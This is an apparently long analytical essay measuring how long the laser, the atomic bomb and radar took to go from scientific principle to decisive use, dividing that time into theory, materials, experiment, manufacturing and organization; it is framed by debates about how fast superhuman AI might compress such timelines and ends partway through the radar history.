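# How long decisive technologies took from scientific principle to deployment, and what greater intelligence could have shortened

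## What a lead time is and how to date it

The lead time of a technology is the calendar time between a stated start and end point. People measure lead times to learn how long it takes to get from understanding a principle to having a working capability in use, and what takes up that time. Seven technologies make good test cases because their histories are well documented and their effects were large: the atomic bomb, radar, the jet engine, the transistor, penicillin, recombinant DNA and mRNA vaccines.

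People who argue about artificial intelligence have recently become interested in lead times. Some expect AI systems much more intelligent than humans to get from scientific principle to deployment far faster than humans have, and they often cite the histories of earlier technologies. Those histories can help only if we know how much of the time was spent thinking and how much was spent on other work, such as building a factory. To work that out, we first have to choose start and end dates, and the choice matters a great deal.

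### Start points and end points

A lead time can reasonably be measured from any of three points. The earliest is the discovery of the phenomenon, when someone publishes the experiment or theory on which the device will depend. The second is the device concept, when someone first describes a machine or product that would use the phenomenon, in enough detail for a specialist to begin work. The latest is the first serious funding, meaning money for a team and not just for one person's spare-time work.

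A lead time can end with the first working device, which may be a bench apparatus that runs for a fraction of a second. It can also end with the first operational use, by someone who needs the result and is not just testing the equipment. Or it can end when people use the technology on a large enough scale to change outcomes such as battles, death rates, or the price of a good.

None of these starting points is the correct one, but some are more misleading than others. Funding dates are easy to find in archives, but they make lead times look too short. Sponsors tend to pay once earlier work has removed the worst doubts, and counting from the funding date leaves out the years that work took. Counting from the discovery of a phenomenon can make lead times look too long, because it can include decades when nobody had any device in mind.

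### Five kinds of work, and none

The work between the two points falls into five shares:

- Theory is the time people spend working out why and whether the thing can work, and designing it on paper.
- Materials is the time they spend finding, purifying or inventing the substances the device needs.
- Experiment is the time they spend building and testing prototypes.
- Manufacturing is the time they spend building plants and learning to produce in quantity.
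- Organization is the time they spend winning a decision, money, staff or approval, and fitting the device into a working system.

What remains is idle time, in which the principle was known and almost nobody worked on it.

Doubtful cases need a rule. Clinical trials count as experiment because they test whether the product works. Regulatory review counts as organization because the data already exist and the developer is waiting for a decision. If an inventor spends three years asking a ministry for money, that time also counts as organization. If the inventor gives up and nobody else asks, the years that follow count as idle.

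Real projects do several of these things at once, so adding up the time each one takes would overstate how long the project took. The critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps, sets the earliest finishing date. Suppose a device needs a design, which takes two years, and a pure material, which takes four, and work on both can start immediately. A prototype test needs both and takes one year. A factory needs only the design and takes two years. The factory is ready after four years (two plus two) and the test ends after five (four plus one), so the project takes five years, and its critical path runs through the material and the test.

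Suppose a genius produces the design overnight. The project still takes five years, because the material takes four. If a chemist instead cuts the material from four years to one, the test can finish in year three, but the factory is not ready until year four. The chemist saves three years of work but shortens the project by only one. With both improvements, the project takes two years. Speeding up one kind of work may therefore not shorten a project by itself, but can shorten it considerably when other work is sped up too.

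This suggests assigning each year of the lead time to the step on the critical path that occupied it. In the original example, four years go to materials, one to experiment, and none to theory, even though the designers worked for two years. For real technologies the division is a judgement, because the records rarely show which steps could have started earlier.

A stage's share of the cost can differ greatly from its share of the time. In 1967 a US Commerce Department panel under Robert Charpie offered a rule of thumb for the cost of bringing a new product to market. Research and basic invention took 5 to 10 per cent, while tooling, plant layout and process design took 40 to 60 per cent. These shares don't show how long each stage took, because one scientist with a small laboratory can spend ten years on a problem for less than a factory costs in a month, and idle time costs nothing.

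### The laser, dated several ways

Reasonable estimates of a lead time can differ widely, as the laser shows. An excited atom can drop to a lower energy state by itself and give off light. In 1917 Albert Einstein published a theory in which passing light of the right frequency can also trigger the drop, and the atom adds its own light to the beam. This process, called stimulated emission, amplifies light only when more atoms are in the excited state than in the lower one, which does not happen in matter at ordinary thermal equilibrium.

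Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, found a way to use the effect to generate microwaves. The magazine Invention & Technology dates his idea to a spring morning in 1951, when he realized that molecules could take the place of free electrons as the source. His group had a working device, the maser, in 1954. In 1958 Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a proposal for doing the same with light, using two facing mirrors to send the beam back and forth through the material. Theodore Maiman built the first laser at Hughes Research Laboratories in 1960.

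The US Air Force first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in Vietnam in 1968. In 1972 it used them to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which American pilots had failed to destroy in hundreds of earlier sorties. The lead times, in years, are:

| Start point | First laser (1960) | First guided bombs in combat (1968) | Use that changed results (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated emission (1917) | 43 | 51 | 55 |
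| First maser (1954) | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Schawlow-Townes proposal (1958) | 2 | 10 | 14 |

So the laser took either two years or more than five decades, depending on the dates chosen. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so people can quote the bottom left of the table to show that technology moves fast or the top right to show that it moves slowly. Small disputes over the start date can matter too. Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, wrote a laser design in his notebook in November 1957. Starting from Gould makes the two-year figure half again as long but barely changes an interval that ends in 1972. The end point also depends on which use one cares about, and a historian of telecommunications would choose a date later than 1972.

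Funding would be a poor start point here. In 1959 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency gave Gould's employer, TRG, about a million dollars to build a laser, but Maiman finished first with much less money. Dating the laser from the TRG contract would give a lead time of about a year, even though that contract didn't fund Maiman's work.

The historian Joan Bromberg attributes the lack of work on amplification in the 34 years between Einstein's theory and Townes's idea to a gap between two fields. Physicists knew about stimulated emission but did not think in terms of feedback, which means returning part of an amplifier's output to its input so that the output sustains itself. Electrical engineers used feedback daily to build oscillators but had little reason to study quantum theory. The war brought the two groups together. Townes himself had designed radar-based bombing systems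 at Bell Labs, as Invention & Technology notes.

This is persuasive, though it probably does not account for all of the delay. Wartime radar also gave physicists good microwave equipment, and Townes would have struggled to build a maser in 1925 however many engineers he knew. The case is better for the laser. Maiman used a synthetic ruby and a photographic flash lamp, and both kinds of component existed before the war. Somebody could probably have built a ruby laser a decade or more earlier if they had thought of it. If so, at least some of the wait was idle time in the strict sense.

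### Earlier attempts to measure the lag

Government agencies took up the general question in the 1960s, mainly because they wanted to know whether their research budgets were worth it. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and pieces of major military equipment, including the Polaris missile, naval mines and a transport aircraft. They identified the science and technology that each system's predecessor had not used and traced it back to 710 "events", each consisting of the conception of a new idea and the first work to test it.

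Basic research directed at a specific problem appeared in weapons about nine years after its conception. Some undirected research, done to extend knowledge in general, took 20 years or more.

The nine-year figure needs care because the teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War and collected their data by 1967, so they could not have found a lag of 40 years, however common such lags were. The project's director, the army colonel Raymond Isenson, conceded that people unversed in wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids could hardly have invented the transistor, and wave mechanics dates from the 1920s. However, the events for each system become sparse more than five years before its development began, which suggests the cut-off did not exclude much slightly older work. It could still have excluded a few old discoveries on which everything else depended.

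The project also found that about 41 per cent of the events for the Lance missile, and 60 per cent for Minuteman II, came after development had started. In at least three cases, including Lance, development went ahead after assurances that the necessary knowledge was available. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that these assurances were not valid. Engineers had extrapolated from experience and been too optimistic. So a government's decision to build something does not show that the principles are fully "known", and the theory and experiment shares do not end at that date.

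The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, sponsored a reply. IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid. It traced some strands back to the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the events it identified were nonmission research, which scientists had done without regard to an application, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The tracing for ferrites, which early computers used for memory, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the early 1950s.

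The two studies contradict each other less than their sponsors supposed. Hindsight looked back about 20 years, while TRACES looked back a century. Each TRACES team also classified events itself, without rules as detailed as the Pentagon's. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Pentagon's result in advance. That may be true, but both agencies were evaluating their own spending, and both got favorable results.

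Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, observed that retrospective studies of this sort have limited credibility among analysts because the choice of innovations tends to be arbitrary. A worse problem is that the samples include only innovations that reached deployment, so the average lead time leaves out principles that have not yet produced a device and devices that engineers abandoned. Kostoff regards the general pool of knowledge as the critical path for applied research. The laser fits that view badly, since the crucial theory was available for more than three decades before anyone used it.

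Battelle, a research organization in Ohio, followed up in 1973 with a study of ten innovations, three of them from TRACES. It timed each one from first conception to first realization, which is close to the interval from device concept to working product. The average was about 19 years, but the video tape recorder took 6 and the heart pacemaker 32, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

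Economists have since estimated the lag using surveys and statistics. In a 1991 study, Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American firms about products that had depended on recent academic research, and found an average of roughly seven years between the research and the first commercial sale. James Adams compared the growth of scientific literature with productivity in American industries, and estimated in 1990 that academic science takes around 20 years to affect productivity. Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before each product, so his method, like the Pentagon's, could not detect longer lags. Adams also used a much later end point than the first sale, because productivity changes only when a whole industry has changed how it works.

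Planners soon used such figures to make forecasts, as *A Survey of SPS 1976* did for solar power satellites. Successor systems in the Pentagon's sample had started development an average of 13 years after their predecessors, and complex ones commonly involved 50 to 100 events. The survey estimated that a solar power satellite and the innovations before it would need 250 to 500 events. It allowed two generations, or 26 years, which put the start of development at the beginning of the twenty-first century. It held that only a tremendous effort in many directions at once could speed this up much.

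But 13 years is the gap between one weapon and the next, so it measures how often the Pentagon started a new missile and is only weak evidence of how fast anyone could have built one. It includes research time, but also budget cycles and the years when a military service was content with the weapon it had.

### Four dates for each technology

The histories that follow measure lead times from two start points, the phenomenon and the device concept, to two end points, the first working device and use on a scale that mattered. They mention first funding and first operational use where these explain something, but do not measure lead times from or to them.

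The date of the phenomenon is that of the first publication that established it, or of the experiment itself if secrecy delayed publication. The date of the device concept is that of the first written proposal specific enough to work from, even if its author had no money and nobody read it. Counting neglected proposals makes some lead times considerably longer, but leaving them out would hide the idle time we want to find. Use on a scale that mattered is the least precisely defined of the four milestones, so each case needs a stated effect that marks the end of the lead time. Where historians disagree about a date, the lead time is a range.

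Counting from the phenomenon, the laser took 43 years to become a device and 55 years to reach use, dated here to the bombing of 1972. Counting from the concept, dated to Schawlow and Townes's published proposal, it took 2 and 14 years. The intervals between stages are often more informative than these totals. The proposal came 41 years after the phenomenon, the device came 2 years later, and it took another 12 years for the device to make a difference in a war.

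## From nuclear fission to the atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

The atomic bomb's development has unusually clear start and end dates. Two German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, in January 1939, and an American aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima six years and seven months later, on 6 August 1945. The American project's accounts and employment records also survive, so we can compare how the project spent its money and its time.

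### The idea and the calculation

In the autumn of 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a British audience that anyone who expected power from atoms was talking "moonshine". A newspaper report of the speech irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently arrived in London, and soon afterwards he thought of a chain reaction. If an element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) each time it absorbed one, the number of reactions could keep doubling, and a large enough lump would release enormous energy. Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

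Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realizing it, thinking they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the uranium might have split, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found much lighter elements in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of fission within weeks.

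The hard step was recognizing fission in results that physicists already had. Once they had recognized it, the chain reaction was easy to see. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, are known to have thought of it in the six years before the news of fission. Three more physicists thought of it independently within about a week of the news.

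It was much less clear that anyone could make a bomb. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. In February 1939 Niels Bohr argued that a rare isotope, uranium-235, caused most of the fission seen in experiments. It makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and chemistry cannot separate it from the other isotopes because they all react the same way. The cost of a bomb therefore depended on how many pounds of uranium-235 it needed, multiplied by how much plant it took to separate each pound, and both numbers were very uncertain.

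In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of uranium's critical mass that ran to many tons. Bohr thought making a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235. Their figure was too low, but it made the bomb look like a feasible, though expensive, engineering project. Their secret memorandum to the British government counts as the device concept. It came 13 months after the discovery of fission was published and required no new equipment, so it could probably have been written several months earlier.

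### Three years of minor commitment

Ord divides the 6.5 years of the American programme into three periods. For about the first six months, the government was not seriously involved. From October 1939 to September 1942, it made a minor commitment and spent about $15 million. Over the next three years, it spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

The middle period began in October 1939, when President Roosevelt received a letter drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, a timeline from the American Institute of Physics' Physics History Network, the committee agreed at its first meeting to provide $6,000 for experiments. Szilard estimated that the graphite alone would cost $33,000, and the $6,000 did not arrive until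 early 1940. Later that year the Navy promised $100,000 for isotope separation, and a new defense research committee promised $40,000 for chain-reaction work. Grants of this size cannot add up to $15 million, so most of that money was probably spent in 1942, and the "minor commitment" was a long period of almost no spending followed by a steep rise.

At Berkeley, Glenn Seaborg's group identified a new element, plutonium, in early 1941 and soon showed that it fissions more readily than uranium-235. This gave the Americans a second route to a bomb. A nuclear reactor, then called a pile, could make plutonium out of ordinary uranium, and chemists could separate it from the uranium because it is a different element.

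Britain moved faster to determine whether a bomb was feasible. In April 1940 it set up a committee, soon codenamed MAUD, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb could be built and could be ready in about two years.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, had a draft of the MAUD report by 14 July, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the US Department of Energy (Gosling 2010). In the popular version, however, the report sat for months in Briggs's safe, and Ord says Briggs filed it away and kept it from the American scientists for five months. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and took the news directly to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October.

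Both accounts can be true, since Briggs could keep the report from his scientists while his superiors were reading it. But then it took the President's office about three months to hear of the findings, not five, and Bush spent part of that time arranging for American scientists to check them. (The only safe in Gosling's account is Bush's. In January 1942 Roosevelt returned a later report to him with the advice to "keep this in your own safe".)

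The story of the obstructive committee calls for some caution. Ord relies heavily on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, and the Physics History Network warns that hindsight sometimes makes Rhodes too critical of how slowly support arrived. The American reviewers were also more capable than the story suggests. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel told Bush that a bomb was certainly not possible before 1945, which disappointed him but was a better forecast than the British one.

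A third Academy report in November 1941 also concluded that a bomb was feasible. In December the United States entered the war, and Bush reorganized the work under three program chiefs. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved building plants and assigned the construction to the Army. The first officer in charge put off buying a site in Tennessee. On 17 September the Army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority for materials.

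### Building before the research was finished

On 12 November 1942 the project's Military Policy Committee decided to go straight from laboratory research to full-scale plants. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plants. He gave that order a day before Fermi's team ran the first reactor, at half a watt, in a racket court under the stands of a Chicago sports field. That experiment is often treated as the point at which the bomb became a practical project. Roosevelt approved $500 million on 28 December.

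Many of the physicists had expected to do all the development themselves and leave engineers only the construction, according to The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*, but that did not happen. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, contractors broke ground in February 1943 on a plant to separate uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the windings. Groves demanded that the first unit be running by July, but it did not start until the autumn. He shut it down in December because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited the magnets. The first four units did not run together until April 1944.

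A second Oak Ridge plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter isotope crosses slightly more easily. Contractors were putting up its half-mile-long buildings before anyone could make a good enough barrier. The plant began production in March 1945.

The plutonium plant was built at Hanford, in Washington State. DuPont broke ground for the first large reactor in August 1943 and started it on 27 September 1944. Within two days the reactor had shut down by itself, because a form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. DuPont's engineers had built in many more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and some of the physicists had complained that this was too cautious. With the extra channels loaded, the reactor had enough power to overcome the xenon. The first plutonium from Hanford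 reached the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, on 2 February 1945.

Robert Oppenheimer's staff at Los Alamos had planned to use similar, fairly simple designs for the uranium and plutonium bombs. In mid-1944 they tested plutonium from a small pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and confirmed Seaborg's warning that reactor-made plutonium contains an isotope that would set off the simple design too early. On 17 July they gave up on that design for plutonium. That left implosion, a much harder method that had been a low priority for most of the laboratory's first year. Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around it, with one new division for the implosion device and another for its explosives, and Conant sent every scientist he could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge.

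Although Gosling describes the project as eliminating the pilot-plant stage entirely, it did have a pilot reactor, which DuPont had pressed for. Without it, Los Alamos would probably not have learned of the plutonium problem until Hanford's first delivery, more than six months later. Ord suggests it was also lucky that no one had established the problem in 1942, because planners might then have dropped plutonium altogether.

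On 7 August 1944 Groves told the Army's chief of staff that a uranium bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945. It was, and bad weather delayed its use by a few days. Los Alamos tested the plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test codenamed Trinity. The uranium bomb, which nobody had tested, destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and killed about 70,000 people at once. A plutonium bomb hit Nagasaki three days later. Japan surrendered within a week, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, so the bombs' part in the decision is hard to isolate. Hiroshima still marks the end of the interval from scientific principle to decisive use, because one aircraft destroyed a city there.

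### Where the money went

Brookings, a Washington research institute, published a breakdown of the project's costs that can be set beside Ord's:

| | Brookings, millions of dollars | Share of Brookings total | Ord's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% | 60% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 4% |
| Special materials and heavy water | 130 | 7% | 6% |
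| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 2% |
| Bombers and air crew training | not counted | | 4% |

The two sets of figures differ less than they seem to, because both come from the same official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Ord includes $76 million that the air force spent on modifying bombers and training crews, which shrinks every other share and accounts for the whole difference between their Oak Ridge figures. His total is still smaller, $1.83 billion against Brookings's $1.89 billion, because he stops counting at the end of August 1945, while the Brookings table runs to the end of December. Gosling gives a total of about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but no breakdown that would explain the gap.

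On any of these counts, most of the money went on making the two explosive materials. Los Alamos and the rest of the research accounted for about 8 per cent. Around two thirds of the total paid for construction and one third for operation, though construction made up 89 per cent of the cost of the gaseous diffusion plant.

Most of the labor also went into construction. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944. Ord puts the total number of people who worked on the project at around 500,000, and the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts it at well over 600,000. Both totals are several times the peak because conditions were bad and workers kept leaving.

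### Insight and grind

The cost table does not necessarily show which parts of the project were hardest. The Nuclear Museum's *Building the Bomb* (2014) comes close to equating cost with difficulty. It says the hardest part was the engineering, not the theory, since Oppenheimer saw the basic concept within minutes of hearing about fission.

Ord more carefully distinguishes "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, from "grind", steady progress that a government can buy with money and less skilled labor. Most real tasks fall between the two. He warns that spending is a good measure of grind but a poor one of insight. Scientists were cheap to employ, but very few were good enough, and other war work, such as radar, also needed them. The Atomic Heritage Foundation gave him an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists, at most about 2 per cent of the project's workers. No country could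 have gained many more elite scientists during the war, whatever it paid. The United States had a good supply partly because Hitler had driven so many out of Europe.

The rival programmes lend some support to Ord's warning, because they missed steps that were neither expensive nor very difficult. British and German physicists both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and ruled it out for reactors. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans, whose project had other troubles too, never found the mistake. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, which do not work without enriched uranium, and missed the lattice arrangement that Szilard had found in a few days in 1939.

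The centrifuge separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The Americans dropped it in November 1942 because the parts kept failing. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with techniques that already existed, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord, following the historian Scott Kemp, thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. So some of the enormous expense at Oak Ridge made up for the lack of an insight that was available in principle. It is less certain that a good centrifuge would have produced the bomb sooner, since the Americans would still have had to manufacture thousands of them.

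The MAUD committee's estimates show that insight also had limits. Its physicists, working four years ahead with almost no data, predicted the energy of the explosion to within a factor of about four. They estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. They could calculate how a nucleus behaves, but the cost of a plant depended on what would go wrong with an industrial process that did not yet exist, which nobody could work out on paper.

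### Buying time with rival methods

In May 1942 Conant and the scientists running the program had four ways of making bomb material: the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium from reactors. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. Groves took the same approach when he arrived. He told the Chicago physicists that a wrong decision was better than none, and that if no reactor design stood out they should try more than one, because time mattered more than money.

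Suppose a government can choose among three methods, each with a 50 per cent chance of working within three years. If it pays for all three at once instead of picking one, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works in that time rises from 50 per cent to 1 − (½)³, or about 88 per cent. Trying them one after another could give the same odds but might take nine years.

In practice, the failures were not fully independent. All the methods competed for the same skilled workers and scarce equipment, and when Oppenheimer warned in July 1943 that a bomb might need three times as much material as expected, they all fell behind at once. No single method of enriching uranium did well enough alone. In 1944 Groves added a fourth process, thermal diffusion, which the Uranium Committee had considered and set aside in 1940. His deputy Kenneth Nichols then arranged the plants in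 series, so that each could work on uranium that another had partly enriched. Developing the methods in parallel had made it possible to combine them, which was more useful than having a spare, though the planners of 1942 had not intended it.

The uranium and plutonium bombs were ready for use within three days of each other. Ord attributes this partly to good scheduling, since managers could move money to whichever branch was falling behind. In hindsight, the close dates also mean that either branch alone would have produced a usable bomb at almost the same time, provided that dropping the other had not disrupted it. The uranium branch cost about three times as much as the plutonium branch and produced fewer bombs. But the planners could not have known in 1942 which branch to cut, and in the summer of 1944 both were in serious trouble. Funding both protected the project in case one failed,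 though the first bomb turned out not to need that protection.

### The calendar, share by share

From the publication of fission it took six and a half years to reach Trinity and a month more to reach Hiroshima. From the Frisch-Peierls memorandum the figures are about five years and five months, and five and a half years. The longest of these intervals, 79 months, divides roughly as follows:

| Period | What set the pace | Share | Months |
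|---|---|---|---|
| January 1939 (fission published) to February 1940 (memorandum) | Working out whether a bomb was possible | Theory | 13 |
| February 1940 to July 1941 (MAUD report) | Finding ways to separate uranium-235, and discovering plutonium | Materials | 17 |
| July to December 1941 (Bush's reorganization) | Getting the American government to decide | Organization | 5 |
| December 1941 to June 1942 (plants approved) | Laboratory trials of the rival methods | Experiment | 6 |
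| June to September 1942 (Groves appointed) | Finding a manager, a site and a high priority | Organization | 3 |
| September 1942 to August 1945 (Hiroshima) | Building the plants and getting them to work | Manufacturing | 35 |

Manufacturing therefore accounts for about 44 per cent of the time, materials 22, theory 16, organization 10 and experiment 8. There is no idle time, because physicists in several countries were working on fission from the month it was announced. Starting the count in 1934, when Fermi produced fission without recognizing it, would add more than four years, most of which physicists spent misreading the evidence.

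The distinction between materials and manufacturing is partly a matter of definition. Oak Ridge was purifying uranium, which would normally count as materials, but its delays came mainly from building and repairing factories. The lack of a suitable diffusion barrier was an exception, and the months lost to it could reasonably be counted under either heading.

Bomb design mostly did not determine the schedule in the last three years. Los Alamos froze the uranium design in February 1945 and then had to wait for Oak Ridge to supply enough uranium. Plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May 1945, and the Trinity test followed in July. If Oppenheimer had received a perfect implosion design on the day he had to abandon the simpler plutonium design, the test might have come about two months sooner, but the date of Hiroshima would probably not have changed.

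The share of time attributed to organization is the easiest to dispute. If the memorandum of February 1940 was reason enough to start building, much of the following 31 months was delay, and organization could account for well over a third of the total. However, in early 1940 nobody had discovered plutonium or separated more than a trace of uranium-235, and the plants of 1943 depended on laboratory work from the previous two years. But Groves also started building before the research was finished, and a government willing to do the same in 1941 might have had a bomb perhaps a year earlier.

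## Radar: from radio echoes to air defence and microwave sets

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and detecting their echoes. Its history contains two lead times. One is for Chain Home, the coastal stations that helped British fighters intercept German bombers in 1940. Chain Home used a principle physicists had known for half a century and parts engineers could already buy. The other is for microwave radar, which was sharp and compact enough to work from an aircraft and depended on a new kind of radio tube, the cavity magnetron. The Birmingham physicists who designed Britain's cavity magnetron had much less to start from than Chain Home's engineers, but the tube went from a first sketch to being ready for manufacture in about nine months.

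### Echoes without a buyer

Heinrich Hertz showed, in experiments he began in 1886 and published in 1888, that metal reflects radio waves. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a collision warning device for ships. A spark transmitter sent out waves, and a bell rang when an echo came back from another vessel. The device worked over a few kilometres, but it could not directly measure distance, and neither the shipping companies nor the German navy would buy it.

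Over the next three decades several people had the idea again. DeGering (2018), in *Radar Contact!*, notes that Guglielmo Marconi urged the use of short waves for detection in 1922, apparently without winning support. In 1931 two British army researchers, W. A. S. Butement and P. E. Pollard, built a small set that used pulses, but the War Office showed no interest. At about the same time Post Office engineers noticed that aircraft flying near a receiver disturbed its reception. Their report on the problem was titled "Interference by Aeroplanes", according to Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision*.

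### The Daventry experiment

In January 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. He and his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that radio waves could not. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, warming a man by two degrees in ten minutes at a range of 600 metres would have taken 30 megawatts, even on very generous assumptions. But Wilkins remembered the Post Office report and calculated that a bomber should reflect enough energy for a good receiver to pick up.

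In February they proposed a detection system based on pulses. A continuous wave can reveal that an aircraft is present, but not how far away it is. With a pulse, the operator can time the echo. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the echo arrives *t* seconds after the pulse leaves, the distance in kilometres is

distance = 300,000 × *t* ÷ 2

The distance to a target is half the echo's delay multiplied by the speed of light, because the pulse travels out and back. An echo that takes a thousandth of a second comes from 150 kilometres away. The operator read the delay from a cathode-ray tube. A spot of light began to cross the screen as each pulse left and jumped when an echo returned.

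The physics was already known. UKSSDC's *1935* points out that the proposal combined two existing lines of research: measuring the height of the ionosphere (the electrified layers of the upper atmosphere) and finding the direction of thunderstorms.

The Air Ministry wanted a demonstration first. On 26 February 1935 a bomber flew back and forth through the beam of the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, while Watson-Watt, Wilkins and one official watched a screen in a field about 10 kilometres from the transmitter. Wilkins had connected two antennas so that the direct signals from Daventry cancelled out and only a reflection would move the trace. The trace moved when the bomber was up to 8 miles away. Government scientists had already used the receiver to study the ionosphere, according to Science Museum Group's *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*. The test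 did not use pulses or measure distances, so it proved only that the echoes were strong enough to detect.

The ministry then released £12,300. The team moved to Orford Ness, on the Suffolk coast, in May and built a pulsed transmitter. By late June they could detect a flying boat at 17 miles. Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration* reports a range of 40 miles within two months of their arrival. The range was over 80 miles by the end of the year.

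The team had chosen a wavelength of 50 metres partly because Wilkins expected a bomber's wings, about 25 metres across, to resonate at it and return a stronger echo, and partly because they could buy powerful transmitting tubes for long waves. Watson-Watt held that engineers should take the third-best design if the second-best would come too late, since the best would never come. When broadcasters crowded the 50-metre band, the team moved to 26 metres and then to about 13, and were surprised that the set worked just as well. The wing calculation had therefore mattered much less than the decision to use existing parts.

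Long waves required large antennas. Chain Home's transmitting towers were 110 metres high, and even these could not form a narrow beam. They sent radio waves across a wide area of sky, so the operator had to work out an aircraft's bearing by comparing the signals in crossed receiving antennas.

### Plotting rooms and telephone lines

In December 1935 the Treasury approved five stations, to be ready by August 1936, but the work ran late. In September 1936 only one transmitter tower stood at Bawdsey, the first station, and its first exercise with the Royal Air Force (RAF) was a disaster. The RAF took over Bawdsey in 1937, manufacturers received orders for 20 sets that November, and the first five stations began continuous operation in September 1938. About 20 were working when war broke out a year later. DeGering dates the first five to August 1937, though he names only three for that year,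 and counts 29 stations by April 1939, while other accounts put the 1939 figure at about 20. He puts the total cost at £10 million, roughly 800 times the money released after Daventry.

A bomber flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres every minute, so a radar report that took ten minutes to reach a pilot was nearly useless. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, built a system to get reports to pilots in time to intercept a raid. Each radar station telephoned its readings to a filter room at his headquarters near London. Neighbouring stations often reported the same raid, so staff there compared their readings and settled on one position. They passed this to the operations rooms of the groups and sectors into which Dowding had divided the country, where plotters moved markers across a large map. The group commander decided which squadrons to send up, and a sector controller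 told the pilots by radio what course and height to fly. Once the bombers had crossed the coast, the radar could no longer detect them, so human observers on the ground took over.

Some of this dated from the First World War, when London's defenders used a central map room where plotters marked the positions of zeppelins from telephoned sightings. The harder problem was steering a fighter towards a moving target. Henry Tizard, the chairman of the Air Ministry's committee on air defence, started trials of such interceptions at Biggin Hill airfield in August 1936, before the RAF had a working radar station.

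Tizard suggested a simple rule for directing a fighter to a bomber. If the bomber's course is at 40 degrees to the line between the two aircraft, the fighter should also fly at 40 degrees to that line, on the same side. The two courses and the line then form an isosceles triangle, and aircraft flying at equal speeds meet at its tip. During one trial, the station commander saw that a controller had made a mistake and guessed a correction by eye. The pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that experienced controllers could do much of the work by judgement. The best of them learned to manage four interceptions at once.

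Chain Home had its decisive test in the summer of 1940. Dowding could keep his fighters on the ground until a raid approached, instead of wearing out pilots on standing patrols. The system was not always accurate. On 15 August operators in the north estimated a raid of well over 100 aircraft at about 30. But the German air force never won control of the air, and on 17 September, the end of this lead time, Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain.

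It is hard to say how much of that was due to radar. William Sholto Douglas, a senior RAF commander, thought that Britain might not have won without it. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* also cites a German mistake as a factor. On 15 August Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, doubted that it was worth continuing to attack the radar stations, because none of those hit so far had stopped working.

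### An American warning without a system

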